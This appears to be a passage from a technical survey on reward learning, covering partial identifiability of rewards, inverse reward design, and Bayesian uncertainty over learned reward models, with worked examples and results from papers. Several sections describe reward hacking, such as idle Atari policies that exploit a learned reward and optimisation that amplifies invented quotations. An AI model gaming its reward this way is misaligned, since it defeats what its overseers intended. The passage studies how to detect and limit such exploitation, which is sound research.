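Some of this ambiguity would remain even with unlimited data. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much would remain for several common kinds of evidence. They treat each kind as a function from the true reward to data. If two rewards produce the same data, no amount of it can tell them apart, and the reward is only partially identifiable. This ambiguity is harmless when every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use, such as the same optimal policy.

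One way to describe the ambiguity is to list the changes to a reward that leave the data the same. Two such changes are potential shaping and redistribution. Potential shaping gives every state a number, called its potential, and adds reward when the agent moves to a state with a higher potential and subtracts it when the agent moves to a lower one. If a room has a potential of 5, the states outside it have a potential of 0, and later rewards are not discounted, the agent gains 5 points on entering the room and loses 5 on leaving, so the additions and subtractions cancel out. Redistribution applies when an action can lead to several next states. It shifts reward between these outcomes while keeping the average reward for the action the same.

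| Evidence, in unlimited amounts | Changes to the reward that it cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| The policy of an optimal agent | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| The policy of an agent that makes random errors, with costlier errors less likely | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping that gives all starting states the same potential; any change to transitions the agent can never reach |
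| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments of any length | Any change to impossible transitions |
| Comparisons of fragments without noise | Multiplying all rewards by a positive number; any change to impossible transitions; in some environments, more |

Noisy comparisons provide more information about scores than perfect ones, which show only their order. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater errs less often as the gap between two scores grows, so the error rate shows how large the gap is. Skalse and colleagues caution that this advantage depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on seeing each pair many times.

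The table also covers the original lava problem. On a map without lava, stepping onto lava is an impossible transition, and none of the kinds of evidence listed constrains its reward. Terrain features keep this ambiguity but collect it into a single weight, where the posterior can represent it and a planner can respond to it.

Most of the uncertainty about a reward model trained on comparisons is epistemic, meaning that further comparisons could reduce it if somebody knew which ones to ask for. People can compare any two texts, so in principle the data could cover every possible response. With many judgements of every response, all following the Bradley–Terry formula, the comparisons would determine the reward up to a constant for each prompt. That constant doesn't affect which response to a prompt is best, but it would matter to a system that compared scores across prompts, for instance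 to decide which answers a person should review. Real datasets cover only a tiny fraction of possible responses, and Skalse and colleagues leave the analysis of finite data to future work.

### What matters in a new environment

Much of this ambiguity is harmless in the environment that produced the data. Skalse and colleagues show that the policies and noisy comparisons in the table contain enough information to find an optimal policy there. Noiseless comparisons may not be enough when outcomes are random, because the agent may have to weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large loss, and a ranking doesn't determine how much larger the loss is.

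The guarantee no longer holds when the agent moves to a new environment. If the agent can reach very different states there, the learned reward depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its tendency to choose some functions over others that fit the data equally well. Even if the states stay the same, small changes to the environment can cause problems. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a slippery gridworld, where an agent that tries to move right ends up directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, each with probability 1/3. The other three moves slip in the same way.

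In one version of the example, reward A gives 1 for any step that ends further right and −1 for any step that ends further left. Reward B gives −1 for a straight step right and 2 for a diagonal one, with the signs reversed for steps to the left. On the slippery map, trying to move right gives an average of 1 under both rewards, because (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. Trying to move left gives −1 under both, and trying to move up or down gives 0. An agent would therefore behave identically under either reward, and no demonstration there could show which one it was following. On a map that isn't slippery, diagonal steps never happen, so the agent would go right under reward A and left under reward B.

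Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this result for a wide class of demonstration-based methods. They measure the distance between two rewards by how differently the rewards rank policies. Whatever the true reward is, at least two of the rewards that fit the data are as far apart as possible in the new environment. At least one of them is therefore too far from the true reward for the data to guarantee good behaviour there. This holds even if the outcomes of actions change in only one state, and by an arbitrarily small amount.

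A different discount factor, the number that sets how much less a later reward counts, has the same effect. Suppose the data came from an agent with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding 90 points to one step and taking 100 from the next leaves that agent's discounted total unchanged, since 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same changes lower the total by 9 points, which may be enough to make the agent choose a different route.

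These theorems concern what the data alone can guarantee. They do not show that a learning algorithm would choose something as contrived as reward B. The slippery case also matters little for a language model that writes a single reply, because the next state is the text so far plus the chosen token. It becomes relevant when the model uses tools or talks with people, because it cannot fully predict their responses. For single replies, new states are the more serious problem. Optimisation moves a policy towards responses unlike those that people compared, and the reward model's inductive bias determines the scores of these new responses.

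Features help with transfer by ruling out rewards. If the reward depends only on terrain, rewards A and B are both ruled out, since they depend on the direction of a step. More generally, when a reward cannot depend on the next state, redistribution is impossible and the theorem about changed outcomes no longer applies. Skalse and colleagues expect that limiting rewards to weighted sums of features may similarly reduce ambiguity, but they do not work out by how much. They also point out that evidence from several environments can reduce ambiguity. This fits with what Ratner's team found, that rewards written separately for several maps did better on new maps.

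But Skalse and Abate note that such a restriction helps only if the true reward obeys it and the learning algorithm always returns a reward that obeys it too. They argue that assuming only one of these would leave most of their negative results in place. In the RGB example, the learned reward obeyed the restriction but the true reward did not.

### Can networks supply their own features?

A neural network may not need a hand-written list of features, because it learns useful ones of its own. A language reward model usually starts from a model that has already learned to predict text, which requires many distinctions that preference labels don't record. Its final hidden state has thousands of dimensions, so it is much closer to the 50 numbers in the harder version of Lavaland than to the two-number embedding. The regression result there suggests that nobody has to name the direction for lava,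 as long as it exists. Simplicity may also help. Skalse and Abate observe that if the true reward is likely to be simple and the algorithm looks for simple rewards, the learned reward can be close to the true one with high probability, as long as the method tolerates errors in its assumptions when only simple rewards are possible.

The reply works only if the true reward is close to a weighted sum of the learned features, both on the responses that people have judged and on those that optimisation will produce. Otherwise the posterior can narrow around a wrong answer, as it did with colours. A fault missing from the comparisons must also have a large enough component outside the directions that the comparisons cover. A model that has learned to predict text may well represent an invented quotation differently from a real one. But training on preferences then adjusts those representations,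 and the Bradley–Terry loss does nothing to preserve a distinction that never affected which response won.

More dimensions may not help, because they can also produce too many warnings. Almost any new text will differ from the training examples in some of several thousand directions. If the posterior is wide in all of them, a harmless change of topic will raise uncertainty as much as an invented quotation, and an agent that avoids uncertainty will avoid both. For the method to work, the learned features would have to make the posterior wider for responses that the reward model scores wrongly than for ones that are merely new.

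Researchers could test this by removing every comparison that involves one kind of fault and training the reward model on the rest. They would then check whether its uncertainty rises on responses with that fault and stays low on unfamiliar but sound responses. Accuracy on ordinary held-out comparisons cannot replace this test, because a model with the RGB weights would correctly judge every comparison between dirt, grass and target.

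## What counts as evidence about the true reward when the reward model is learned

Even with good features, a method can infer the wrong reward if it models its evidence incorrectly. In inverse reward design (IRD), the evidence is a designer's decision to keep a reward that worked in an environment she knew. Nobody chooses the weights of a learned reward model this way, because gradient descent fits them to annotators' choices. An inference method can use those choices as evidence, or it can treat the finished reward model as if a designer had chosen it.

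### The annotators' choices as evidence

Suppose that annotators compared N pairs of responses, and that they preferred aᵢ to bᵢ for prompt xᵢ. If r were the true reward, the Bradley–Terry formula would give their choices the probability

P(choices | r) = ∏ᵢ σ(r(xᵢ, aᵢ) − r(xᵢ, bᵢ))

Multiplying this likelihood by a prior over r gives a posterior, up to a constant. Ordinary training keeps one best-fitting network, while a Bayesian method keeps every reward function in its hypothesis space and weights each by how well it predicts the choices.

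The sum over alternatives that made IRD hard to compute has only two terms per comparison here, because each annotator chose between two responses. Testing a candidate reward requires scoring the responses in the data set, with no planning. Testing 1,000 candidate networks on 100,000 comparisons, the number of comparisons Gao and colleagues used, takes 200 million scores. The formula doesn't need named features, since r can be any function from text to a number.

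Part of IRD's reasoning is unnecessary here. A handwritten reward gives lava a weight of 0, which the inference has to discount, but comparisons contain no value for responses that nobody compared. However, the formula leaves out how the team used the reward model afterwards. If they trained a policy against it, read the policy's answers and were satisfied, their satisfaction is also evidence about the true reward, and the comparisons don't include it.

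### The finished reward model as evidence

To keep IRD's reasoning, one can treat the trained reward model r̂ as the proxy and its prompts and sampled responses as the training environment. The likelihood becomes

P(r̂ | r) = exp(β V(r, r̂)) / Σ exp(β V(r, r′))

where V(r, r′) is the average score, under r, of the responses that a policy optimised for r′ gives to the training prompts. The sum runs over every reward model r′ that the team might have ended up with.

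This formula doesn't need named features either. *Active Inverse Reward Design* inferred a true reward with hundreds of interaction terms from choices between linear proxies. This was possible because a proxy affects the inference only through the behaviour it produces.

Most of the computation goes into optimising policies. Suppose there are 100 possible proxies, including r̂, and 1,000 candidates for the true reward. Each proxy needs its own policy, so the team must do 100 reinforcement learning runs. It can then evaluate all the candidates on the same responses from those policies, just as the gridworld tests in *Active Inverse Reward Design* used trajectories from 100 proxies to evaluate a million candidates. If the team instead follows Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who included each candidate as a proxy in its own sum, the 1,000 candidates need policies too.

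| | Annotators' choices | Finished reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Policies to train | 0 | 100, or 1,100 if each candidate joins its own sum |
| Scores to compute | 200 million | About 100 million, with 1,000 responses per policy |
| Named features needed | No | No |

Neither column includes the cost of producing the 1,000 candidate networks.

Best-of-n sampling would avoid the training runs. A team could draw 64 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and score them all with every candidate reward model. The table of 64 million scores would show which response each reward model scores highest and how all the others score that response. But choosing among 64 responses is weak optimisation, and it may miss the responses that reinforcement learning would find.

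The assumption behind the likelihood is a bigger problem than the computation required. IRD assumes that a proxy is more likely when it leads to good behaviour, but gradient descent selects a network for how well it predicts annotators' choices. In the overoptimisation experiments, a network could predict those choices reasonably well and still lead to bad behaviour when a policy was optimised hard against it. Inference based on IRD's assumption would treat the faults of an overoptimised policy as things the designer wanted.

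Once the method has used the comparisons, the network's weights also add no evidence, because gradient descent computed them from those comparisons. New evidence has to come from people who look at the trained policy. If they would have rejected a reward model that led to bad answers, their decision to keep this one is a choice of the kind IRD describes.

Such a choice can also take much less computation to model. If a team trains five reward models and a policy for each, then picks the best-behaved policy, the sum in the likelihood has five terms and needs five runs. *Active Inverse Reward Design* found that as few as five choices from small random sets led to better behaviour in new environments than one choice from the full set. A small set often lacks the best option, so the designer's choice shows which of several imperfect behaviours she prefers. However, the designers in those tests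 were simulated and answered exactly as the likelihood assumes.

The assumption can be useful even when it is false. In the harder version of Lavaland, IRD avoided the lava when given the regression proxy, although nobody had chosen that proxy for the behaviour it produced. The proxy did lead to good behaviour on the training map, which had only familiar terrain and little for a planner to exploit.

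### How optimisation creates unfamiliar responses

The Lavaland robot encountered lava because it was moved to a new map. A language model can produce outputs unlike those its reward model was trained on, even on the prompts the language model was trained on.

With a KL penalty of strength λ, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) · exp(r̂(x, y)/λ)

where π₀ is the reference policy. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the reference policy's responses contains an invented quotation, and that the reward model gives these responses one point more than all the others. With λ = 0.1, optimisation multiplies their odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and 69% of the optimised policy's responses contain an invented quotation. If the reference policy wrote the 200,000 responses in the comparisons, only about 20 of those had one.

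So for a learned reward model, "training environment" has to mean the responses that people judged. A system that checked for unfamiliar prompts would have flagged nothing here. The uncertainty that matters is about the optimised policy's responses, which keep changing during training.

People who read the optimised policy's answers would have far more chances to spot the quotations than the annotators had. But their approval is evidence only about the amount of optimisation they checked. A rarer fault might appear in one in a billion reference responses and also earn an extra point. With λ = 0.1, it would appear in about 0.002% of the optimised responses, so a reader would probably never see it. Halving λ to 0.05 would raise the share to 33%.

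### Errors that repeat

Both likelihoods treat mistakes as random. This weakness of IRD matters more with thousands of comparisons, because a bias that many annotators share looks like a large amount of independent evidence.

Suppose that the two responses in each pair are equally good, but that annotators choose the longer one 60% of the time. The true reward predicts 50%, while a false reward that scores longer responses higher predicts 60%. On average, each comparison multiplies the odds in favour of the false reward by about 1.02. After 100 comparisons the odds have grown by a factor of 7, and after 1,000 by a factor of more than 500 million. The posterior ends up with almost all its probability on the designer wanting long answers, and more data of the same kind strengthens the error. The formula could correct for length, but only if somebody had thought of length, and the method would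 then depend on a named feature again.

### When two sources conflict

A second source of evidence can expose a bias in the first. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, give the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. A method that learns from her words will assign a high probability to her preferring toast, while one that learns from her behaviour will assign an equally high probability to her preferring cake. At least one method relies on a false assumption, such as that people always say what they want.

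The standard Bayesian approach is to multiply the two likelihoods, which works badly when the sources conflict. If one source puts a weight at 0 and the other at 10, each with Gaussian error of standard deviation 1, and the prior is flat, the combined estimate is 5 with a standard deviation of 0.7. The standard deviation would be the same if the sources had agreed. The conflict should increase the uncertainty, but the posterior is concentrated around a value that neither source supports.

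Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the agent to fall back on a broader distribution over rewards instead. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, draws a random proportion b and simulates a set of runs, with a share b from an agent that optimises one of the two original rewards and the rest from an agent that optimises the other. Inverse reinforcement learning then finds a single reward that explains the mixture, and repeating this with new proportions gives the distribution. They prove that optimising any reward in this distribution earns at least as much true reward as optimising the worse of the two original rewards. When the two agents agree on some aspect of behaviour, every reward in the distribution preserves it.

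One test of the method used a small gridworld kitchen, where flour can become pasta or dough, and dough can become cake or toast. One reward gave 3 points for cake, the other gave 3 for toast, and both gave 1 for pasta. The agent had to avoid actions that would rule out a possibly desirable outcome. With this method it made the dough, which kept both cake and toast possible. A broader variant recombines the two rewards feature by feature, so it also allows for both rewards being wrong and only pasta having value. With that variant, the agent left the flour unused, so it was protected against more kinds of error but got less done.

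The broader variant needs explicit features because it swaps individual weights between the rewards. The original method's guarantee also uses features, since it depends on matching the average feature counts of the two agents. For text, part of the guarantee would hold without features. A policy that answers like policy A with probability b, and otherwise like policy B, has an average true reward between theirs, whatever the true reward is. Finding a neural reward that leads to this mixture is the hard part. Each draw from the distribution takes a complete run of inverse reinforcement learning, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that this could take too much computation to be practical in realistic environments.

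Conflict between sources also reveals only the errors they don't share. If a company trains an AI judge on its annotators' choices, the judge and the annotators may both overrate long answers, and the method will treat their agreement as a reason for confidence. Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

### What the evaluator believed

Some errors in feedback occur because evaluators misread the behaviour they are judging. In an early experiment with human feedback, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes believed that it was grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour even though they wanted the hand to grasp the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating feedback as a judgement of the behaviour that the evaluator believed she saw.

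In their model, the true reward is a weighted sum of features, and the evaluator applies the right weights to the features she believes are present. In one of their examples, an evaluator scores computer code and overlooks a security vulnerability. Suppose her weights are −10 for a vulnerability, −2 for syntax errors, 1 for simplicity and 3 for validity, and she reads blocks A to C correctly.

| Code block | Vulnerability | Syntax errors | Simplicity | Validity | Her score |
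|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 1 (unnoticed) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

A method that takes her scores literally has four equations and four unknown weights. The only solution gives a vulnerability a weight of 0. This solution is wrong, but the method has no uncertainty left about the weights.

A method with access to her beliefs codes the unnoticed vulnerability as 0. Her scores then contain no information about the vulnerability weight, so it keeps its prior, as the lava weight did. If she also scores a valid block in which she does notice a vulnerability, giving it −7, the method recovers the weight of −10, even if she still misses the vulnerability in block D.

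Lang and Forré prove that this works in general if the true feature list of every possible output is a linear combination of the feature lists that evaluators believed they saw. In particular, evaluators must sometimes notice each kind of fault. If they never notice one kind, knowing their beliefs can prevent false confidence about that fault's weight in the reward but can't determine the weight.

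This approach depends on explicit features more than any other in this section, because it requires both the real features and the believed ones. Lang and Forré suggest replacing them with the internal activations of a large pretrained network. One version of the network would represent what actually happened, and another the evaluator's understanding of it. The second might be an earlier training checkpoint, or the same network prompted to think like a typical human evaluator. A linear layer would learn the reward from the evaluator's version and then be applied to the accurate one. Nobody would have to name the features, but there would have to be a linear map that translates both versions' activations into human features. Lang and Forré call their way of imitating the evaluator speculative, and they have not tested the proposal.

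In the simplest case, which needs no imitation, evaluators saw an agent's final answer but not its log of actions. The reward model can be trained on the final answers alone, so that it can't learn to associate the evaluators' approval with anything in the log.

### How much information a safe proxy needs

All these methods try to extract more reliable information about the true reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies how much information a highly capable agent would need. The paper assumes that the designer fixes the proxy in advance without knowing the agent's environment, and that the agent knows this environment and finds the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The true and proxy rewards depend only on outcomes. The proxy can be any function of outcomes, and the paper gives neural reward models trained on human choices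 as one example. It describes the relation between the two rewards with a single number, their mutual information in bits.

Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V†, set between the values of two kinds of ignorant behaviour. In the first, an untrained robot moves at random and falls over, which is useless but harmless. In the second, a superintelligent robot maximises a randomly chosen reward and may rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.

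Their main theorem gives the least information that a proxy must carry for the agent to reach the threshold:

bits ≥ D(V†, ε) / p

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments, for the outcome where that average is highest. The number ε is the expected true reward from optimising an uninformed reward, plus half its standard deviation. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities V† and ε.

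A simple case shows where the division by p comes from. Suppose outcomes fall into a million groups and only one group will turn out to be attainable, but the designer doesn't know which. The agent will choose the outcome with the highest proxy reward in that group. For this choice to be reliably safe, the proxy must rank a safe outcome first in most of the groups, which takes separate information for each group.

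With V† = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits, so if p is one in a million, the designer needs 2.3 million bits. A comparison supplies at most one bit, so that takes at least 2.3 million comparisons, roughly eight times the largest data set that Aouad and colleagues used. If p is one in a billion, the minimum is 2.3 billion comparisons. Marklund and colleagues argue informally that realistic values would make the requirement prohibitive, but they don't estimate p for any real system.

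The theorem assumes that true rewards are independent across outcomes, so learning about one outcome provides no evidence about another. A second version allows groups of similar outcomes to share a reward but keeps the groups independent. Neither version needs explicit features, and the independence assumption would be undermined if a short list of features were enough to determine the true reward. If four weights determine it, for example, specifying each to 10 bits takes 40 bits, however many outcomes there are. How far the result applies to language models therefore depends on how much the true rewards of different responses have in common. If honesty matters in the same way across millions of responses, a judgement about one is evidence about the others, and the information required could be far lower than the theorem implies.

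Where the assumptions hold, reward uncertainty alone doesn't avoid the bound. An agent that infers a posterior from the comparisons and maximises the average reward under that posterior is still maximising one fixed function of outcomes. Marklund and colleagues suggest two remedies: let the agent keep learning about human preferences while it acts, or limit how hard it optimises. For the second, they prove that under a mild condition, for any positive number of bits, some proxy with no more than that much information does better on average than the best uninformed policy at some strength of KL-limited optimisation. They prove only that such a strength exists, and a designer would still have to find it without seeing the true reward.

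## Bayesian inference over the weights of a learned reward model

With the annotators' choices as evidence, inference no longer requires planning, but each candidate reward is still a whole neural network, and there are far too many to search. The most direct way to adapt the gridworld methods is to train one network as usual, freeze all of it except the last layer, and infer a posterior over that layer's weights. The reward is then a weighted sum of features, as it was in Lavaland, and the features are the outputs of the frozen layers.

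### Sampling the last layer

*Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) tried Bayesian inference over the weights of a learned reward model on Atari games, using a method called Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX). *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) developed the method further.

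Older Bayesian methods for learning a reward from demonstrations must find the best way to act under each candidate reward before testing it. On an Atari game, that means training an agent for more than ten hours per candidate. Bayesian REX avoids this by using rankings of demonstrations, and it works in three steps.

1. Train a network that turns each game state s into an embedding φ(s), then freeze it.
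2. Run every demonstration through the network once and add up its embeddings. The total for demonstration τ is Φ_τ.
3. Sample the weights w. The reward for a whole demonstration is w·Φ_τ, so testing a candidate requires only these totals.

The likelihood is the Bradley–Terry formula with one factor per ranked pair:

P(rankings | w) = ∏ σ(β(w·Φ_better − w·Φ_worse))

Here β represents how reliable the rankings are. Samples are drawn with Markov chain Monte Carlo. Each step proposes a small change to the weights, always accepts it if it raises the posterior probability, and sometimes accepts it otherwise. After enough steps, the weights the chain visits are samples from the posterior.

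With 12 demonstrations and an embedding of 64 numbers, each sampling step needs 12 dot products, or 768 multiplications. If the earlier layers could change too, each step would require running the whole network on every frame of every demonstration. Brown and colleagues drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop, using 66 ranked pairs.

The same shortcut works for evaluating a policy, as it did with feature counts in IRD. Once the policy's average total embedding is known, taking its dot product with each weight sample gives a distribution over the reward the policy would earn.

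The method depends on the quality of the embedding. Brown and colleagues worried that an embedding trained only on the rankings might overfit to them and miss features that matter to the true reward, so they also trained it on four tasks that need no labels: predicting the player's action from two successive states, predicting the next state, estimating how far apart in time two states are, and reconstructing the image. Each task trains the embedding to encode different information. Training on the rankings and these tasks together gave better results than either alone.

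### Results on five Atari games

The main experiment used 12 mediocre demonstrations per game, ranked by their true scores. The researchers hid the score and the number of lives from the learner, drew 200,000 posterior samples, and trained some agents on the average of the sampled rewards and others on the most probable reward. They compared these agents with published results for T-REX, an earlier method that fits one reward network to the same rankings and has no posterior. The table gives true game scores, averaged over 30 runs for the trained agents.

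| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Posterior average | Most probable reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 5,505 | 5,870 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 391 | 393 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 488 | 135 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 735 | 606 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,119 | 961 |

The posterior average beat T-REX in three games and lost in two. This is weak evidence about the value of a posterior, because Bayesian REX also used a differently trained embedding. The last two columns are a fairer comparison, since they share an embedding and a set of samples. Averaging helped a great deal in Enduro, somewhat in Seaquest and Space Invaders, and not at all in the other two games. But each agent maximised a single fixed reward, so none acted on uncertainty.

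### Policies that exploit the learned reward

Brown and colleagues used the uncertainty in the posterior to evaluate policies after training. For each policy, they computed the average predicted reward and the 5th percentile, which the reward exceeds in 95% of the samples. One of the policies did nothing. In Beam Rider, an idle player survives until the emulator stops after 99,994 steps, so a tiny positive reward per step adds up to a large total. In Breakout, the idle player never releases the ball.

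| Policy | True score | Average prediction | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, best partly trained agent | 2,587 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| Beam Rider, idle | 0 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 |
| Breakout, best partly trained agent | 41 | 13.9 | 6.2 |
| Breakout, idle | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 |
| Breakout, agent trained on the most probable reward | 401 | 98.2 | −370.2 |

In Beam Rider, the posterior revealed the exploit, because the idle policy had the highest average and by far the lowest 5th percentile. In Breakout, ranking by 5th percentile put the best policy last and put the idle policy above the weakest partly trained agent, whose 5th percentile was 0.5. Someone choosing by 5th percentile would have picked an agent that scores 41 over one that scores 401. Brown and colleagues suggest this happened because no demonstration scored above 32, so the demonstration rankings didn't rule out that a player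 should hit only the lower rows of bricks. When they added one run of each suspect policy to those rankings and repeated the inference, the best policy's 5th percentile rose to 289.1 and the idle policy's fell to −13.5. These two labels were enough to correct the ordering of the policies, but someone first had to know which two runs to label.

The Beam Rider result is also less impressive than it looks. The gap between the average and the 5th percentile was 1,660 for the idle policy, 64 times the gap of 26 for the best partly trained agent. But the idle run was 34 times as long, and uncertainty about the reward per step adds up over steps as the reward does. Per step, the idle policy's gap was only about twice as large.

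Brown and colleagues also scored human demonstrations of equal length, which removes this effect. In Beam Rider, a person played well, played badly, pretended to play without hitting anything, or steered into enemy fire. The 5th percentile and the average both ranked all four correctly. The gap between them stayed between 5.8 and 6.6, and was smallest for the worst demonstration. In Enduro, a racing game, the gap stayed between 351 and 363 for everything from good driving to ramming other cars. In these tests, the learned reward scored bad play lower, but the width of the posterior hardly varied. A language reward model usually gives one score to a whole response, so it would lack the extra warning that long games provided.

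### A Gaussian around the trained weights

Language-model researchers usually replace the sampling with the Laplace approximation. It takes the trained weights as the centre of the posterior and fits a Gaussian there, wide in directions where changing the weights barely worsens the fit and narrow where the fit soon gets worse. For the last layer of a Bradley–Terry reward model, the covariance of this Gaussian is H⁻¹, where

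H = λI + Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) uᵢuᵢᵀ

Here uᵢ is the difference between the features of the two responses in comparison i, pᵢ is the model's predicted probability for the recorded choice, and λ is the precision of the prior.

Suppose λ = 1 and the responses in each of 100 comparisons differ in only one feature, by 1, with the model predicting each choice at 73%. Each comparison adds 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.2, to the precision of that feature's weight. The precision rises from 1 to about 21, so the variance falls from 1 to 0.05. If a feature never differs between the two responses, its weight keeps a variance of 1, as the lava weight did. Near-certain choices provide little further evidence about the weights, since a comparison that the model already predicts at 99% adds only 0.01 to the precision.

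*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) contrasts this posterior with a simpler representation of uncertainty, which treats all last-layer weights within a fixed distance of the trained ones as possible. That region is a ball, equally wide in every direction, while the Laplace posterior is an ellipsoid, wider in the directions that the comparisons left undetermined. A method meant to distinguish lava from dirt needs uncertainty that varies by direction in this way.

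Fitting a Gaussian over only the last layer's weights takes little computation. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), that layer has about 512 weights on top of a frozen language model, so the covariance matrix has about 262,000 entries. A full covariance matrix for a billion weights would have 10¹⁸. The method adds the Gaussian after ordinary training and uses it to choose which comparisons to ask people for, so poor variance estimates waste some labels but don't send a policy towards bad responses. According to *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), each variance requires one run of the network plus a calculation that grows with the square of the number of features. With 4,096 features, that calculation takes about 17 million multiplications, far fewer than a network with billions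 of weights needs for a single token.

Researchers can get a posterior over the last layer's weights with almost no extra computation, but it may not be wide where the reward model is likely to be wrong.

### A posterior over adapters

In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) extended the Gaussian to weights throughout the network. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, called an adapter, to a weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-8 adapter has 65,536 weights instead of 16.8 million.

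Their test followed the design of Gao and colleagues. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of responses from a 1.4-billion-parameter language model, and a proxy reward model with 70 million parameters was trained on those labels. For each of 1,000 prompts, the researchers sampled 12,500 new responses and selected the one with the highest proxy score, with or without a penalty based on the score's standard deviation or variance.

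With the plain score, the gold reward began to fall once there were many candidates. The penalty reduced this overoptimisation. An ensemble of separately trained reward models did significantly better than a single unpenalised model, and an ensemble whose members each had a Laplace posterior did better still. The penalty also grew as selection became stronger, as would be expected if the variance is higher where the proxy is unreliable.

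However, strong selection favours extreme scores, and a response with extreme features can have high variance whether it is good or bad. The experiment reports average gold scores, which can't show how often the penalty rejected an excellent response. The candidates also came from the same language model that wrote the training pairs, so best-of-n selection found rare responses but not the new kinds that reinforcement learning can produce. Yang and colleagues claim in their conclusion that the method also works in reinforcement learning, but their results section covers only best-of-n. Because the proxy was so small, the experiment is best read as an early demonstration that the approach can help.

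### A posterior over the preference itself

A newer method, variational in-context reward modelling (ICRM), puts a distribution on the output and leaves the weights fixed. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) train a reward model that reads some example comparisons before it judges a new pair. The distribution is over z, the unknown probability that the first response is better by the standard the examples illustrate.

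The network's last layer produces two numbers per response, a utility u and a confidence score s. For responses a and b, the distribution over z is a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. Its mean is σ(u_a − u_b), as in Bradley–Terry, and its concentration τ, which controls how narrow it is, comes from the two confidence scores. Training favours distributions that predict the recorded choice and penalises distance from a flat distribution. The penalty has weight λ/N, where N is the number of examples, so the distribution can be narrower when there are more examples.

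The researchers trained versions of ICRM with 3 and 4 billion parameters on up to 16 examples. On RM-Bench, a benchmark of difficult comparisons, the larger version's accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. An ordinary reward model scored 70.2% with no examples, and a language model acting as judge scored 70.3%. ICRM's leads over these two are smaller than its standard deviation of 1.0 over four random seeds. Its advantage is that people can steer it with examples, which they cannot do with a fixed reward model. When the examples reversed the usual standard, ICRM's judgments matched the reversed standard up to 89% of the time.

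Its calibration results are also about steering. Hong and colleagues flipped a share of the examples and measured what share of the model's judgements flipped with them. With 64 examples, the average gap between the two shares was 0.076, and the model's gap was lower than the judge's for every number of examples tested. In a separate test with 32 examples, removing the penalty raised the gap from 0.10 to 0.25, so the prior contributed most of the benefit. However, a mixture of flipped and unflipped examples is a form of disagreement, and a model can track disagreement closely without detecting that a response is unfamiliar.

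The theory gives a reason to doubt that the confidence score measures ignorance. Hong and colleagues prove that, with a flat prior, the best concentration for a training pair is

τ* = 2 + N/λ

With the preferred λ of 0.1, the best concentration is 12 for one example and 162 for 16. An unweighted Bayesian update on a single choice would give 3. The formula does not depend on the prompt, the responses or the relevance of the examples, so a network could reach the best concentration by giving the same confidence to every pair with the same number of examples. A trained network may still be less confident about strange text, but the training objective does not require this.

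The theorem also shows that predicted preferences stay away from 100%, which Hong and colleagues describe as preventing overoptimisation. This limits confidence on training pairs, but Gao and colleagues measured a different problem, a fall in true reward as a policy optimised the proxy. An ICRM reward can make moderate predictions and still rank a bad response first.

Hong and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model with 1.7 billion parameters on mathematics, using several different rewards in separate runs. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, the model solved 53.8% after training with ICRM, 51.4% with an ordinary reward model and 50.4% with a program that checks answers. The lead over the ordinary reward model is 12 problems, and ICRM with λ = 0.5 reached only 50.2%. ICRM was also given eight examples of correct and incorrect reasoning. The experiment shows that an ICRM reward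 can train a policy, but it did not test whether the uncertainty stops the policy from exploiting the reward model.

### When the embedding is wrong

The main weakness of a last-layer posterior is that it treats the embedding as certain. In the earlier example with two numbers per terrain, lava got a lower variance than dirt because the embedding had no separate direction for lava. Drawing more samples from the last layer would not have helped, since every sample used the same two numbers.

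Training only one embedding can leave out most of the variance. Suppose that two embeddings explain the comparisons equally well, and that a response scores 3 with the first and −1 with the second, each with a variance of 0.05. The average score is 1, and each embedding's score is 2 away from it, which adds 2² = 4 to the variance and brings the total to 4.05. A team that trained only the first embedding would report a score of 3 and a variance of 0.05.

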